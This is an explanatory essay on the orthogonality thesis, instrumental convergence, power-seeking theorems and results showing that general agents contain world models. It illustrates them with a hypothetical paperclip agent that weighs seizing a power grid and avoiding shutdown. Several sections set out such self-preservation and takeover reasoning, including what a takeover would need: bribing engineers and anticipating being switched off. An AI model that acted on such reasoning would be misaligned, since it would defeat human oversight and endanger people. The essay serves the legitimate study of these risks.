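# Does Competence at Pursuing Goals Bring the Ability to Judge Reasoning?

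## Two claims about capable, goal-directed AI

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as it can, and which is skilled enough to pursue that goal on an enormous scale. In the short 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined well-meaning programmers who make a mistake in designing the goal of a superintelligence, a mind that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. The machine turns first the Earth and then growing stretches of space into paperclip factories, and it resists anyone who tries to change its goal. The story illustrates the claim that a capable AI with a single fixed goal could do great harm, however innocent the goal sounds, because almost any goal gives it reason to gather resources and to keep people from stopping it.

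Many people who hear the story think it contradicts itself. They reason that a machine able to outwit every government and rebuild the planet would have to be very good at telling truth from error, so it could not be too stupid to see that paperclips are not worth it. This objection depends on a second claim, that competence at pursuing goals brings the ability to judge reasoning. Some add that an agent with that ability would see that its goal or its plan was foolish.

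The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the objection its best-known form in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He called such scenarios "self-refuting" because they need an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains and "yet so imbecilic" that it causes havoc through elementary misunderstanding. For Pinker, part of intelligence is working out what a speaker meant by an instruction. In the same essay he writes that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence", so he is not predicting that a machine that really was after paperclips would reconsider its goal. *Orthogonality*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, addresses a different intuition, that it would be stupid for a superintelligence to pursue things people find boring or pointless. That intuition concerns whether a machine would find its own goal worth having, rather than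 whether it would understand what its makers meant.

Bostrom's 2003 definition of superintelligence includes "general wisdom", and he argues in the same paper that, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning, a superintelligence would do it better than human thinkers. The paperclip maximizer in his original story was therefore already meant to be wise. The dispute is over whether wisdom is compatible with its goal of making paperclips.

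### Goals and expected utility

A system is goal-directed if an observer can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it picks actions for their expected effect on some outcome. This definition leaves open whether the system has wishes or experiences. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* uses a rougher test: an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals. A thermostat more or less passes this test too, so it takes less capability to have a goal than to be good at reaching it in unfamiliar conditions.

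A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps with a final goal. For the paperclip maximizer, making paperclips is a final goal, while getting steel, electricity and the cooperation of a mining company are instrumental goals. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) calls working out the right instrumental goals a hallmark of intelligence, so he expects a superintelligent system to reflect on them. He regards how often it would reflect on its final goal as an open question. A plan for buying steel can be foolish if it is a poor way to get paperclips made, but much of the disagreement is about whether there is any standard by which a final goal can be foolish.

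The standard account of choosing well is that an agent should maximise expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, given the agent's goal. For each action, one multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, and adds up the results:

expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the action) × (utility of the outcome)

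*Universal Intelligence*, a 2007 paper by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, describes a game that shows how this works. A player guesses how many heads will come up in a toss of two 50-cent coins, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the probability of one head is 0.5, and the probabilities of no heads and two heads are 0.25 each. Counting utility in dollars, guessing "one" has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.50, and either of the other guesses has an expected utility of 0.25.

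Now suppose that each coin in fact lands heads 80 per cent of the time. Two heads come up with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and exactly one with probability 0.32. The best guess is now "two", which earns an average of 64 cents a round. A player who has the same goal as before but still believes the coins are fair keeps guessing "one" and averages 32 cents, so the false belief halves the player's winnings.

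### What "intelligence" means in the orthogonality thesis

Legg and Hutter base their definition of intelligence on games like this one. An agent sends actions to an environment and gets back observations and a reward, a number rating how good its situation is. Its success in one environment is the expected sum of its rewards. They then combine its success across every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, giving more weight to simpler environments. In their words, intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

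Truth and argument do not appear in that definition. Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) nonetheless treats learning and understanding as "implicit" in it, because they enable an agent to succeed. This raises the question of how much understanding success requires, and of what.

Even on this definition, good reasoning can lead to a worse result than bad reasoning. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Anyone who answers "yes" gets the note. By the thirteenth round a sensible player will have settled on "yes", but in that round the questioner shoots whoever says it. A dim player who never noticed the pattern might say "no" and live. They conclude that what matters is taking the actions one would expect to succeed, and that a fair test should reward sound reasoning on average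 even if it sometimes ends badly.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell's definition is close to theirs: roughly, an entity is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to get it what it wants, given what it has perceived. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon quote both definitions as accounts of instrumental intelligence, skill at finding means to given goals. They contrast these with Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". They take this to describe general intelligence, meaning cognitive ability across virtually all the domains in which humans have it, including reflection on goals. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with the general of an army, who has to keep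 deciding what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

The orthogonality thesis uses the narrower notion. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) holds that, in principle, "more or less any level of intelligence" can go with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means something like "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A very capable system's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, a Philippine island, or to calculate decimals of pi forever.

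The "more or less" allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for complicated motives, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong says the thesis is false if taken literally. He defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not unmanageably complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

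Bostrom's thesis is also about what is possible, and it does not imply that every combination of intelligence and goals is equally likely or easy to build. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people often move from this modest claim to a much bolder one, that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation. Very tall people can become jockeys, but hardly any do. Similarly, the orthogonality thesis could be true even if competence and good judgement went together in most of the systems people actually build.

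### The parts of judging reasoning

To judge reasoning is to tell whether a claim has support, a step follows or an argument is good, regardless of whether one then acts on the verdict. Several different abilities fall under that description:

- Having accurate beliefs about the environment: how much wire is in the warehouse, what a mine closure does to the price of steel, how the neighbours will take the news of a second factory.
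- Checking the steps of a solution, as when someone goes through a proof or a computer program line by line and finds where it breaks.
- Knowing how reliable one's own conclusions are. The usual term is calibration, the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. If it is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the statements it makes with 90 per cent confidence are true.
- Assessing arguments that no test settles, for instance about what caused the First World War or whether a promise binds when nobody would find out.
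- Assessing one's own goals, which means asking whether the thing one is after is worth having.

It is possible to have one of these without another. A proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, has no beliefs about warehouses or anything else in the world. Müller and Cannon point out that a chess program has no information about anything outside the game, not even what the pieces look like. A forecaster who says "50 per cent" before every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but cannot predict the result of any toss.

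A person's goals can be separate from how well he plans and reasons, as in a case Bostrom borrows from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would always choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on another day. Parfit thought certain preferences of this kind irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, and observes only that such a man could be an impeccable planner with accurate beliefs and only valid inferences.

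These examples are limited evidence, though, because the programs are narrow and Parfit's man is invented. The abilities could still grow together in a system with broad competence, and claims that a clever enough machine "would know better" usually rest on that idea.

### Three versions of the link

The weakest version of the claim is that success needs accurate beliefs. An agent cannot reliably steer events in many different situations without information about how the world responds to its actions. The coin player who lost half the takings is a small example, and Legg and Hutter's remark about understanding is also a claim of this kind.

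A bolder version of the claim is that success at pursuing goals brings skill at judging arguments in general. On this view, a system that has had to tell good evidence from bad in thousands of practical matters would carry that skill over to history, philosophy and ethics. Müller and Cannon lean this way when they raise the concern that superintelligent skill at choosing means would seem to require understanding agents, their intentions and their ethical reflections. This version requires more than accurate beliefs about steel and neighbours, because an agent may be wrong about ethics and still make just as many paperclips.

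The strongest version adds that skill at judging reasoning would lead the agent to drop a bad goal. Only this version conflicts with the paperclip story. A maximizer that has accurate beliefs and is good at spotting bad arguments still maximizes paperclips, presumably more effectively. The strongest version therefore needs a further premise about what makes a goal bad and why that should lead the agent to change it. Dropping a bad plan is easier to explain, because an agent can find that a plan serves its present goal poorly and still keep the goal.

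Each stronger claim needs its own evidence. If a system predicts steel prices well, that is some evidence for the claim about beliefs, but so far none for the claim that it would give up paperclips.

### Ability, exercise and action

All three versions also fail to distinguish whether a system can judge reasoning, whether it does so, and whether it acts on its judgment. For example, an auditor who signs off false accounts may lack the training to spot the fraud, may have the training but not have looked, or may have seen the fraud and signed because the client pays well.

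Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a proposition from being able to conclude that it is true. Anyone can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but greater intelligence makes it harder to conclude that it is, because the proposition is false. So if a machine never concludes that its goal is bad, it may lack the ability, or it may be able to consider the idea but have no good grounds for accepting it.

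Whether a system exercises its ability to judge reasoning depends on what it does without a prompt. An examiner who asks "is this argument sound?" has already picked out the argument and raised the question. An agent in the middle of a task has to do both for itself. Müller and Cannon list four ways an intelligent agent might keep a bad goal: it could be unable to reflect on goals, be able to but not do so, reflect but never revise the goal, or revise it but still not act. They think all four conflict with what we know about humans, though Häggström disputes what this implies for machines.

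On action, *If Anyone Builds It* describes an AI that turns everything it can into tiny titanium cubes. Once it was smart enough, it could "ace a written exam on ethics" and probably work out the most moral action much better than people can. It would still choose its own actions by calculating which option yields the most cubes. People dispute whether a mind can be like that. But if it can, its exam results are evidence only of its ability. Its behaviour alone wouldn't show whether it had judged its goal either, because a machine that never asked whether cubes were worth making would produce the same cubes as one that asked, decided they were not, and carried on.

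## How pursuit of a single goal could cause harm

The argument that a single fixed goal could lead to harm has four steps. First, an agent has a final goal that stays the same. Second, it searches for the plan with the best expected result. Third, for a great many goals, the search leads to the same few means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Fourth, some of those means bring the agent into conflict with people. Most of the formal work concerns the third step, known as the thesis of instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals.

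### From a harmless goal to a conflict

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), argued that AI systems with harmless goals might still do harm. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to have "drives" to improve themselves, protect their goals from alteration, protect themselves from damage, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", whether or not it involves an urge. Bostrom, who made a similar argument in 2012, points out that people fill out tax returns without having what would normally be called a drive to do so. They do it because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of other things they want.

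Omohundro's usual example is a chess robot. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on his website Self-Aware Systems, the robot's only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. He argues more briefly in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that a robot plays no chess when it is off, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on. An ordinary chess program would never reach this conclusion, because it considers only legal moves. To reach it, a system would have to search over actions in the world and have information about itself as part of that world.

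Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article in an online reference work, describes some of this self-knowledge. An agent won't see more computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program and that it achieves more on more hardware. A system could also come to seek computing power with less understanding. If programmers add computing power and the system then does better, training may reinforce whatever behaviour led to the extra power.

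As for the first step, Bostrom expects the agent itself to keep its final goal fixed, since an agent that stops wanting paperclips will probably make fewer of them. But Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goal.

Unrelated goals can lead to the same means. Arbital compares making diamonds with making paperclips. The products have almost nothing in common, but the best way to carry energy to a diamond works is probably also the best way to carry it to a paperclip factory. Continued operation is useful to both agents because each can do more for its goal if it is still running tomorrow. An article in Scientific American applies this to a robot told only to fetch coffee, which has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch. Better cognition makes a plan more likely to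 work, so it is worth having if it doesn't take too many resources. Matter, energy and computing power are useful because they can go into factories, backup copies or defences.

An agent could come into conflict with people without being hostile to them. Bostrom notes that people could threaten the agent or its goal, and that they are also physical resources. An agent calculating decimals of pi might cooperate with people as long as cooperation yields more decimals. If it came to expect more decimals from destroying humanity, its behaviour would change at once. However, Bostrom says that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent without the technology to acquire and use them easily, and that competitors of similar strength complicate the calculation in ways nobody fully understands.

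### The choice in numbers

Suppose an agent runs a paperclip workshop and has a year to work. If it carries on as normal, it will make 1 million clips. It could instead spend three months taking over the regional power grid and the factories that run on it. If that works, it will have 20 times the capacity for the remaining nine months, enough to make 15 million clips. If it fails, people will switch the agent off and it will make none. The agent estimates the chance of success at 60 per cent.

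carry on: 1 million clips

seize the grid first: 0.6 × 15 million + 0.4 × 0 = 9 million clips

The ranking is the same if the agent's goal is instead to calculate decimals of pi, assuming that the number of decimals is roughly proportional to its computing power. If carrying on yields 2 trillion decimals, seizing the grid yields an expected 0.6 × 30 trillion = 18 trillion, which is again nine times as many. More generally, if carrying on produces *x* of whatever quantity the agent wants, seizing the grid produces an expected 0.6 × 15*x* = 9*x*. The comparison doesn't depend on the content of the goal, which is the core of the convergence argument.

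It drops out only because of what the example assumes. Output grows in proportion to resources, the agent always wants more, and it doesn't care what happens to anyone else who uses the grid. Changing the chance of success or the goal can reverse the ranking:

| What the agent wants | Chance of seizing the grid | Carry on | Seize the grid first |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many clips as possible | 60% | 1 million clips | 9 million clips |
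| As many decimals of pi as possible | 60% | 2 trillion decimals | 18 trillion decimals |
| As many clips as possible | 5% | 1 million clips | 0.75 million clips |
| At least 1,000 clips | 60% | 99% chance of reaching the target | at most 60% |
| Clips, with a blackout as bad as losing 20 million of them | 60% | worth 1 million clips | worth −3 million clips |

In the third row, the gamble is too risky. The break-even chance is one in fifteen, or about 7 per cent. In the fourth, the workshop can almost certainly meet the target, so a gamble that might end in shutdown only makes success less likely. In the last row, a successful takeover causes a blackout, which the agent cares about.

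A small target isn't a complete safeguard, however. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep testing whether they meet the specification, and gather more resources for more tests, as long as it loses nothing by doing so. The same could happen with the target of 1,000 clips. Suppose the agent has made them and is 99 per cent sure they are all up to standard, and that control of the grid would allow enough tests to raise this to 99.99 per cent. If a takeover has a 60 per cent chance of success, and people would respond to a failed one by switching the agent off but leaving the clips alone, then the chance of ending up with 1,000 good clips after an attempt is 0.6 × 0.9999 + 0.4 × 0.99, or about 99.6 per cent, which is higher than the 99 per cent without one. If people would scrap the clips as well, the chance after an attempt falls to about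 60 per cent.

The example also leaves out plans between doing nothing new and seizing the grid. Suppose the agent could buy extra electricity and be certain of making 4 million clips. With a 20 per cent chance of success, seizing the grid would make 3 million clips on average, which is better than carrying on but worse than buying electricity. To show that agents would converge on a means, one has to show that nothing else serves most goals better. Arbital sets the same requirement and gives the example of a $20,000 plane ticket, which would get a traveller to San Francisco but isn't worth buying if another ticket costs $400.

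### What the power-seeking theorems prove

These payoffs are invented, so they can't show what most goals would favour. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to find out by counting goals. In the philosopher David Thorstad's simplified account of their proof (*What power-seeking theorems do not show*, 2024), an agent moves through a finite set of states and collects a reward that depends on its current state. The agent's goal is the list of rewards for all the states.

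In a small example, an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three states in six ways, and in four of them the highest reward is in the room. An agent patient enough to care only about where it ends up therefore has reason to avoid shutdown under two thirds of the possible goals, even though shutdown is no worse in itself than the other states.

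To generalise this, Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as an average over the reward functions the agent might have:

power = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (value of the best policy from the state − reward in the state itself)

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to the future. Subtracting the current reward makes power depend only on what the agent can still bring about, and the factor in front keeps power finite as γ approaches 1. They prove that if the sets of futures available from one state include, after relabelling, all those available from another, the first state has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards. Under similar conditions, moving towards the larger set of options also tends to be the best action.

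That result is about keeping options open. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. A 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares deals with resources directly. It divides the universe into regions. Suppose the state of one region can change an agent's utility by at most *c*. If the agent could gain more than *c* by using that region's resources elsewhere, every optimal plan extracts them. Thorstad replies that this is unsurprising for an agent that cares little about the region where people live. The designers choose how much weight the agent gives that region, and with a large enough weight the agent would bring resources into it.

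Thorstad makes a similar objection to counting goals. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the true moral values of these acts rank another act above helping, but nobody concludes that a moderately decent person is likely to harm her. A count of possible goals predicts behaviour only if design and training select goals roughly at random, and the theorem does not show that they do.

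He also uses the theorem's method of counting states to argue against it. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. In the small case above, with three Dreamland states and two states in the room, the highest reward is in Dreamland under 60 per cent of the possible assignments. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to go there. If Turner and colleagues accept this, they have found an easy way to keep agents harmless. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are alike, their argument no longer rests on counting states but on what the agent cares about. The objection is strong because the number of states in such a model depends partly on how someone chose to describe the situation.

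### Whether agents would pursue what is useful

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, splits the convergence thesis into the claim that power would be useful for most goals and the claim that agents would pursue it. Thorstad also separates them, using himself as an example. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that the argument for catastrophe needs a third claim, that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The last row of the table is a case where power is useful but the agent doesn't pursue it.

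Gallow also asks what instrumental rationality would favour if an agent's desires were picked at random. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping existing desires and towards having more choices later. He finds no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. Thorstad draws on Gallow to argue that disempowering people could also reduce the agent's options, for instance by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

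In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin asks what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. He concludes that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative. A natural way to define promoting a goal is making it more likely than it would be if the agent did nothing, but this definition fails when doing nothing is the best option. Suppose a job applicant will get the job by doing nothing and lose it by sending any follow-up message. Doing nothing clearly promotes the applicant's goal, but it doesn't meet the definition because it can't make the goal more likely than itself.

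He then applies this to Bostrom's argument. Trying to acquire extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal better than trying to acquire none, but that is frightening only if agents often have to choose between those two. The relevant comparison is between extreme and moderate amounts, and for many goals, trying to acquire extreme amounts is no better, or even worse. He is no more likely to manage to buy a stick of gum with a million dollars than with one dollar, and great wealth would defeat the goal of belonging to the middle class.

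For open-ended goals such as calculating pi, Sharadin distinguishes having resources from pursuing them. Vast resources might be useful, but trying to get them is harder than trying to get a moderate amount and can fail more disastrously. The grid example supports his point when the chance of success is 20 per cent, since buying electricity is then the better plan. At 60 per cent, however, seizing the grid has an expected yield of 9 million clips, compared with 4 million from buying electricity. His argument undermines the claim that almost any goal gives a reason for extreme measures, but it offers little reassurance about an agent that has an open-ended goal and good reason to expect success.

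### How much the claim can predict

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) tries to preserve what is true in the convergence thesis. He considers an expected-utility maximiser with a random goal. The goal is random in the sense that no outcome has an advantage over another in advance, no pattern of preferences is ruled out, and the agent is almost certainly not indifferent between all outcomes. At any point, the agent can bring about some set of "lotteries" (probability distributions over final outcomes). The larger that set, the more power the agent has.

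If one option offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent will almost surely choose the larger set, and will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. Tarsney thinks this supports several of the familiar claims. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could get roughly the same one by doing nothing, so survival gives an agent at least as much power. He considers the case for resources a bit more tenuous, because it assumes that resources help with any goal.

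Gallow warned that it becomes trivial to say power is valuable if power is defined as the ability to pursue your ends without any drawback. Tarsney's definition doesn't mention the agent's own ends, so it avoids the worst of this problem, but his first results are still simple and hold only under strict conditions. Real choices rarely meet those conditions, because most actions close off some option that another action leaves open.

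He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which of them a random agent will prefer. His proof uses two options and four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving a one-in-three chance of each of the others. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to one in two, leaving a one-in-six chance of each of the others. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one prefers the first option, because it is then certain to be satisfied, whereas the second gives it a five-in-six chance. An agent that is happy with only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a one-in-two chance of being satisfied instead of one in three. Which option gives more power therefore depends on how easy the agent is to please, so someone who doesn't know its goal can't predict which it will prefer.

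The thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Few things could be more useful than such power for almost any goal. Tarsney expects the thesis to predict relatively little in a world with many strong rivals, where seeking power is dangerous and rules out things like a quiet private life. He adds that one agent's power needn't reduce anyone else's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with whatever another suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

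None of this shows that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, and Tarsney says he hasn't argued that they will be. The formal work still supports the claim that an agent with an open-ended goal, few other concerns and a good chance of success would have reason to seek a great deal of power. How likely anyone is to build such an agent depends on training and design, and the theorems include almost no assumptions about either.

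### The judgements a harmful plan requires

Seizing the grid is a long way from guessing coin tosses, and an agent that could do it would have to get many things right. The plan calls for at least four kinds of judgement:

- Predicting shutdown. The agent has to work out that people can turn it off, what would prompt them to do it, and what that would do to its output.
- Comparing plans. It has to weigh seizing the grid against buying electricity and against carrying on. With the figures above, it needs to know whether its chance of success is higher than about 27 per cent, the point at which seizing the grid overtakes buying.
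- Modelling people. It has to anticipate who will notice the missing power, what they will believe about it, and which engineers would accept a bribe.
- Spotting errors in its own planning. Suppose that a plan has 30 steps and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of containing a fatal mistake. The whole plan then has about a 55 per cent chance of working. If the agent catches nine in ten of those mistakes beforehand, the figure rises to about 94 per cent.

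An agent that made bad estimates might still attempt the takeover and do damage while failing, but a successful one would need accurate beliefs and some ability to find flaws in a plan. Assuming that the agent is stupid therefore doesn't defend the story.

Other kinds of judgement are less obviously necessary. The agent has to estimate the probabilities in the calculation, but the utilities come from its goal, so it doesn't have to ask whether paperclips are worth making or weigh the moral case for leaving the grid alone.

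Modelling people comes closest to moral reasoning. To win over a conscientious engineer, the agent might have to predict which moral arguments would convince her. Predicting this is different from judging whether the arguments are good, but if she is hard to fool, it may take some of the same skill.

Thorstad calls the general difficulty the "wise fool problem". Many versions of the argument treat an agent as wise enough to disempower humanity but too foolish to represent and respond to the reasons against doing so. He points out that existing AI systems can already reproduce a wide range of humanlike moral judgements, so we can't simply assume that a far more capable system would fail to understand that disempowering humanity is wrong. The list above does little to rebut this point about understanding, because an agent might well have abilities that its plan doesn't need. It does show that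 the agent could carry out the plan without responding to those reasons. Thorstad replies that we also need an argument that the agent would lack moral motivation, and that a theorem that builds this lack into the agent's rewards doesn't provide one.

An agent might not need broad competence to do serious harm. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) focuses on systems that make and carry out plans, with a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power over people would bring about. These systems need to outperform the best humans only at some tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. Bostrom likewise allows that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational in every domain. If planning, strategic awareness and superiority in a few such areas are enough, a system could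 be mediocre at philosophy or history and still be dangerous. It could also make up for some of its gaps by relying on others, since Bostrom observes that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own.

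## What success at many goals requires an agent to know

An agent that could seize a power grid would need accurate beliefs about engineers, steel and its own chances of success. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved something close to this in *General agents contain world models*. They showed that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. This is the strongest formal support for the claim that success needs accurate beliefs, which is the weakest version of the link between competence and the ability to judge reasoning.

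A world model is information inside an agent that can be used to predict the effects of the agent's actions. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people use the term for anything from simulators to video generators. Richens and colleagues use it to mean the probabilities of each next situation, given each current situation and action.

The idea dates back at least to 1970, when Conant and Ashby published a theorem under the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. But Richens and colleagues point out that the "model" in that theorem can be a rule that takes the same action in every situation, which hardly counts as knowledge of the system.

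### Environments, goals and competence

The environment in the 2025 theorem has a finite number of states, and the agent always has at least two actions. When it takes action *a* in state *s*, the environment moves to state *s′* with probability P_ss′(a). The agent sees the current state in full. The environment is "Markov", which means the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

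Suppose a machine in the paperclip workshop makes a good clip with probability 0.7 each time the agent loads it and pulls the lever. Otherwise the wire jams, but the agent can always clear the jam and load the machine again.

A simple goal is to bring about some state or action now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, and the number of simple goals in it is its depth, so "fetch wire, load the machine, pull the lever" has depth three. A goal can also allow a choice between sequences. Richens and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to either repair a broken machine or find an engineer and report the fault. To do well, the robot has to choose the option that is more likely to work.

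The agent itself is a policy, a rule that takes the history so far and a goal and returns an action. The theorem assumes nothing about how the policy works inside. It assumes only competence, which means that for every goal up to some depth *n*,

chance that the agent succeeds ≥ (1 − δ) × chance that the best possible agent succeeds

Here δ is the agent's failure rate. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 achieves it at least 40 per cent of the time. This condition is called a regret bound because it limits how much worse the agent does than the best possible agent.

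### The theorem and how the proof works

Richens and colleagues prove that, for any *n* greater than 1, the agent's policy alone determines an estimate P̂_ss′(a) of each probability, with an error of at most

|P̂_ss′(a) − P_ss′(a)| ≤ √[ 2 P_ss′(a) (1 − P_ss′(a)) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

When δ is small and *n* is large, the error in the estimate scales as O(δ/√n) + O(1/n). The proof shows how to compute the estimate. An observer gives the agent a series of goals and watches its first action each time, without examining the agent's internal workings.

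For the clip machine, the observer offers the agent a choice between two goals. One is to press the green button and then get a good clip at most *k* times in ten pulls of the lever. The other is to press the red button and then get a good clip more than *k* times in ten pulls. The buttons only commit the agent to a goal. Once it has pressed one, it can't improve its odds, because both goals require exactly ten pulls, so it only has to judge which outcome is more likely. Pressing the button is one step and each pull adds two (one for getting to the loaded machine and pulling, and one for the result), so the depth is 21.

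The observer then raises *k* and watches for the point where the agent changes buttons:

| Threshold *k* | Chance of at most *k* good clips | Chance of more than *k* | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | red |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | green |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | green |

A perfect agent switches at seven, and dividing seven by ten gives an estimate of 0.7. The agent would also switch at seven if the true probability were anywhere between about 0.65 and 0.74, so ten pulls give only a rough estimate. With a hundred pulls, the steps between possible estimates are ten times smaller.

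An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong threshold, but not by much. If δ is 0.5, the agent can pick the less likely goal as long as its chance is at least half that of the better one. Either button is acceptable at thresholds of six and seven, so the switch could come at six, seven or eight, and the estimate could be 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. At a threshold of five the agent still has to press red, because 15 per cent is far less than half of 85.

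### How competence and depth change the bound

The table below gives the largest error that the theorem allows for the clip machine:

| Goal depth | Pulls of the lever | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 201 | 100 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.14 |
| 2,001 | 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

Even an agent that achieves its goals only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must have quite accurate information about the machine, if those goals are very long.

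For rare events, the allowed error can be larger than the probability. If the lever had a 1 per cent chance of starting a fire, the allowed error at depth 21 would be about 3 percentage points, even for a perfect agent. Ten pulls will probably start no fire, so in a ten-pull test about fires the agent would make the same choices as one that believed the lever never starts one.

The guarantee doesn't hold for agents that care only about the next step. If such an agent has two levers and wants a clip immediately, it needs to know which lever is more likely to produce one, but it would choose the same lever whether the chances were 90 and 80 per cent or 20 and 10. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind reveal nothing about any single probability. The same choices would be right in an environment where every action had the same effects, whatever the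 probability of those effects. The agent may still have a world model, but it doesn't need one to succeed.

They also tried the recipe on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. For goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 when the agents had learned from 500 steps of experience and 0.034 when they had learned from 10,000. The estimates were good on average even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. However, these agents had explicit world models from the start and planned with them, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from behaviour but does not test whether an agent built without one would acquire it.

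### Relaxing the assumptions

The original theorem requires a minimum level of competence at every goal of a given depth, though the proof uses only a small set of them. This requirement becomes demanding at great depth. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that no imperfect agent whose actions depend only on the current state and the goal can stay below any fixed failure rate at every depth. For example, if an agent is 1 per cent less reliable than the best agent at some step, and a goal requires that step 500 times, its chance of success relative to the best agent's falls to 0.99^500, which is less than 1 per cent.

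*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent does well on average over a set of test goals, and allows it to randomise. The average error in the recovered probabilities is then small too. This is closer to real systems, which do well at most tasks of some type and badly at a few.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, still requires competence at every goal but also allows randomised policies, provided that δ is below one half. Without that limit, an agent could choose its button by coin toss every time and still succeed at least half as often as the best agent, but its choices would reveal nothing. Randomisation also loosens the guarantee. For a perfect agent and 100 pulls of the lever, the allowed error rises from 0.046 to about 0.069.

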